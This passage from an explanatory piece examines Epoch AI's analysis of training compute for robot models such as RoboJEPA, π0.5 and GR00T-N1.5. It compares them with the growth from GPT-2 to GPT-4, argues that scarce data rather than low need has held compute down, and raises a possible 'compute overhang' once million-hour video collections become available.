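Developers use as much compute as their data can support, and robot data have been scarce, so Epoch AI's 1 percent does not show that robots need only a hundredth of a language model's compute. The RoboJEPA models had learned nearly all they could from their data, so a thousand times the compute would have improved them very little, however much a general-purpose robot eventually requires.

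Epoch AI reaches a similar conclusion by looking at who builds the models. Google, NVIDIA and Meta all train robot models, and all of them have trained other models with far more compute, so they could have used more for robots if it made the robots much better. Epoch AI suspects that a shortage of data and the limits of robot hardware are holding back progress. It bases the point about data on correspondence with experts and on public statements, not on measurements.

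OpenAI's GPT-2 used about 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP in 2019. GPT-4, four years later, used about 2.1 × 10^25, or 11,000 times as much, so GPT-2's compute would have been a very poor guide to what a useful assistant would require. The robot model π0.5 used about 30 times as much compute as GPT-2 and a fifth as much as GPT-3, including the training of the models it was built on. Robot models may be at a similar stage, but the comparison can't show that their compute will grow in the same way.

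If data stop being the constraint, compute could rise much faster than the trend line. 10^26 FLOP is about 170 times GR00T-N1.5's total, and reaching it at the past rate of growth would take more than three years. But companies that already train language models own the necessary chips and could make the jump in a single model. Epoch AI calls this a possible "compute overhang" and thinks it could make robots improve faster. The million-hour video collections that companies had assembled by late 2026 are large enough to begin testing that. At 2,560 tokens a second, a single pass through one would take more than five times the compute of the largest RoboJEPA model.
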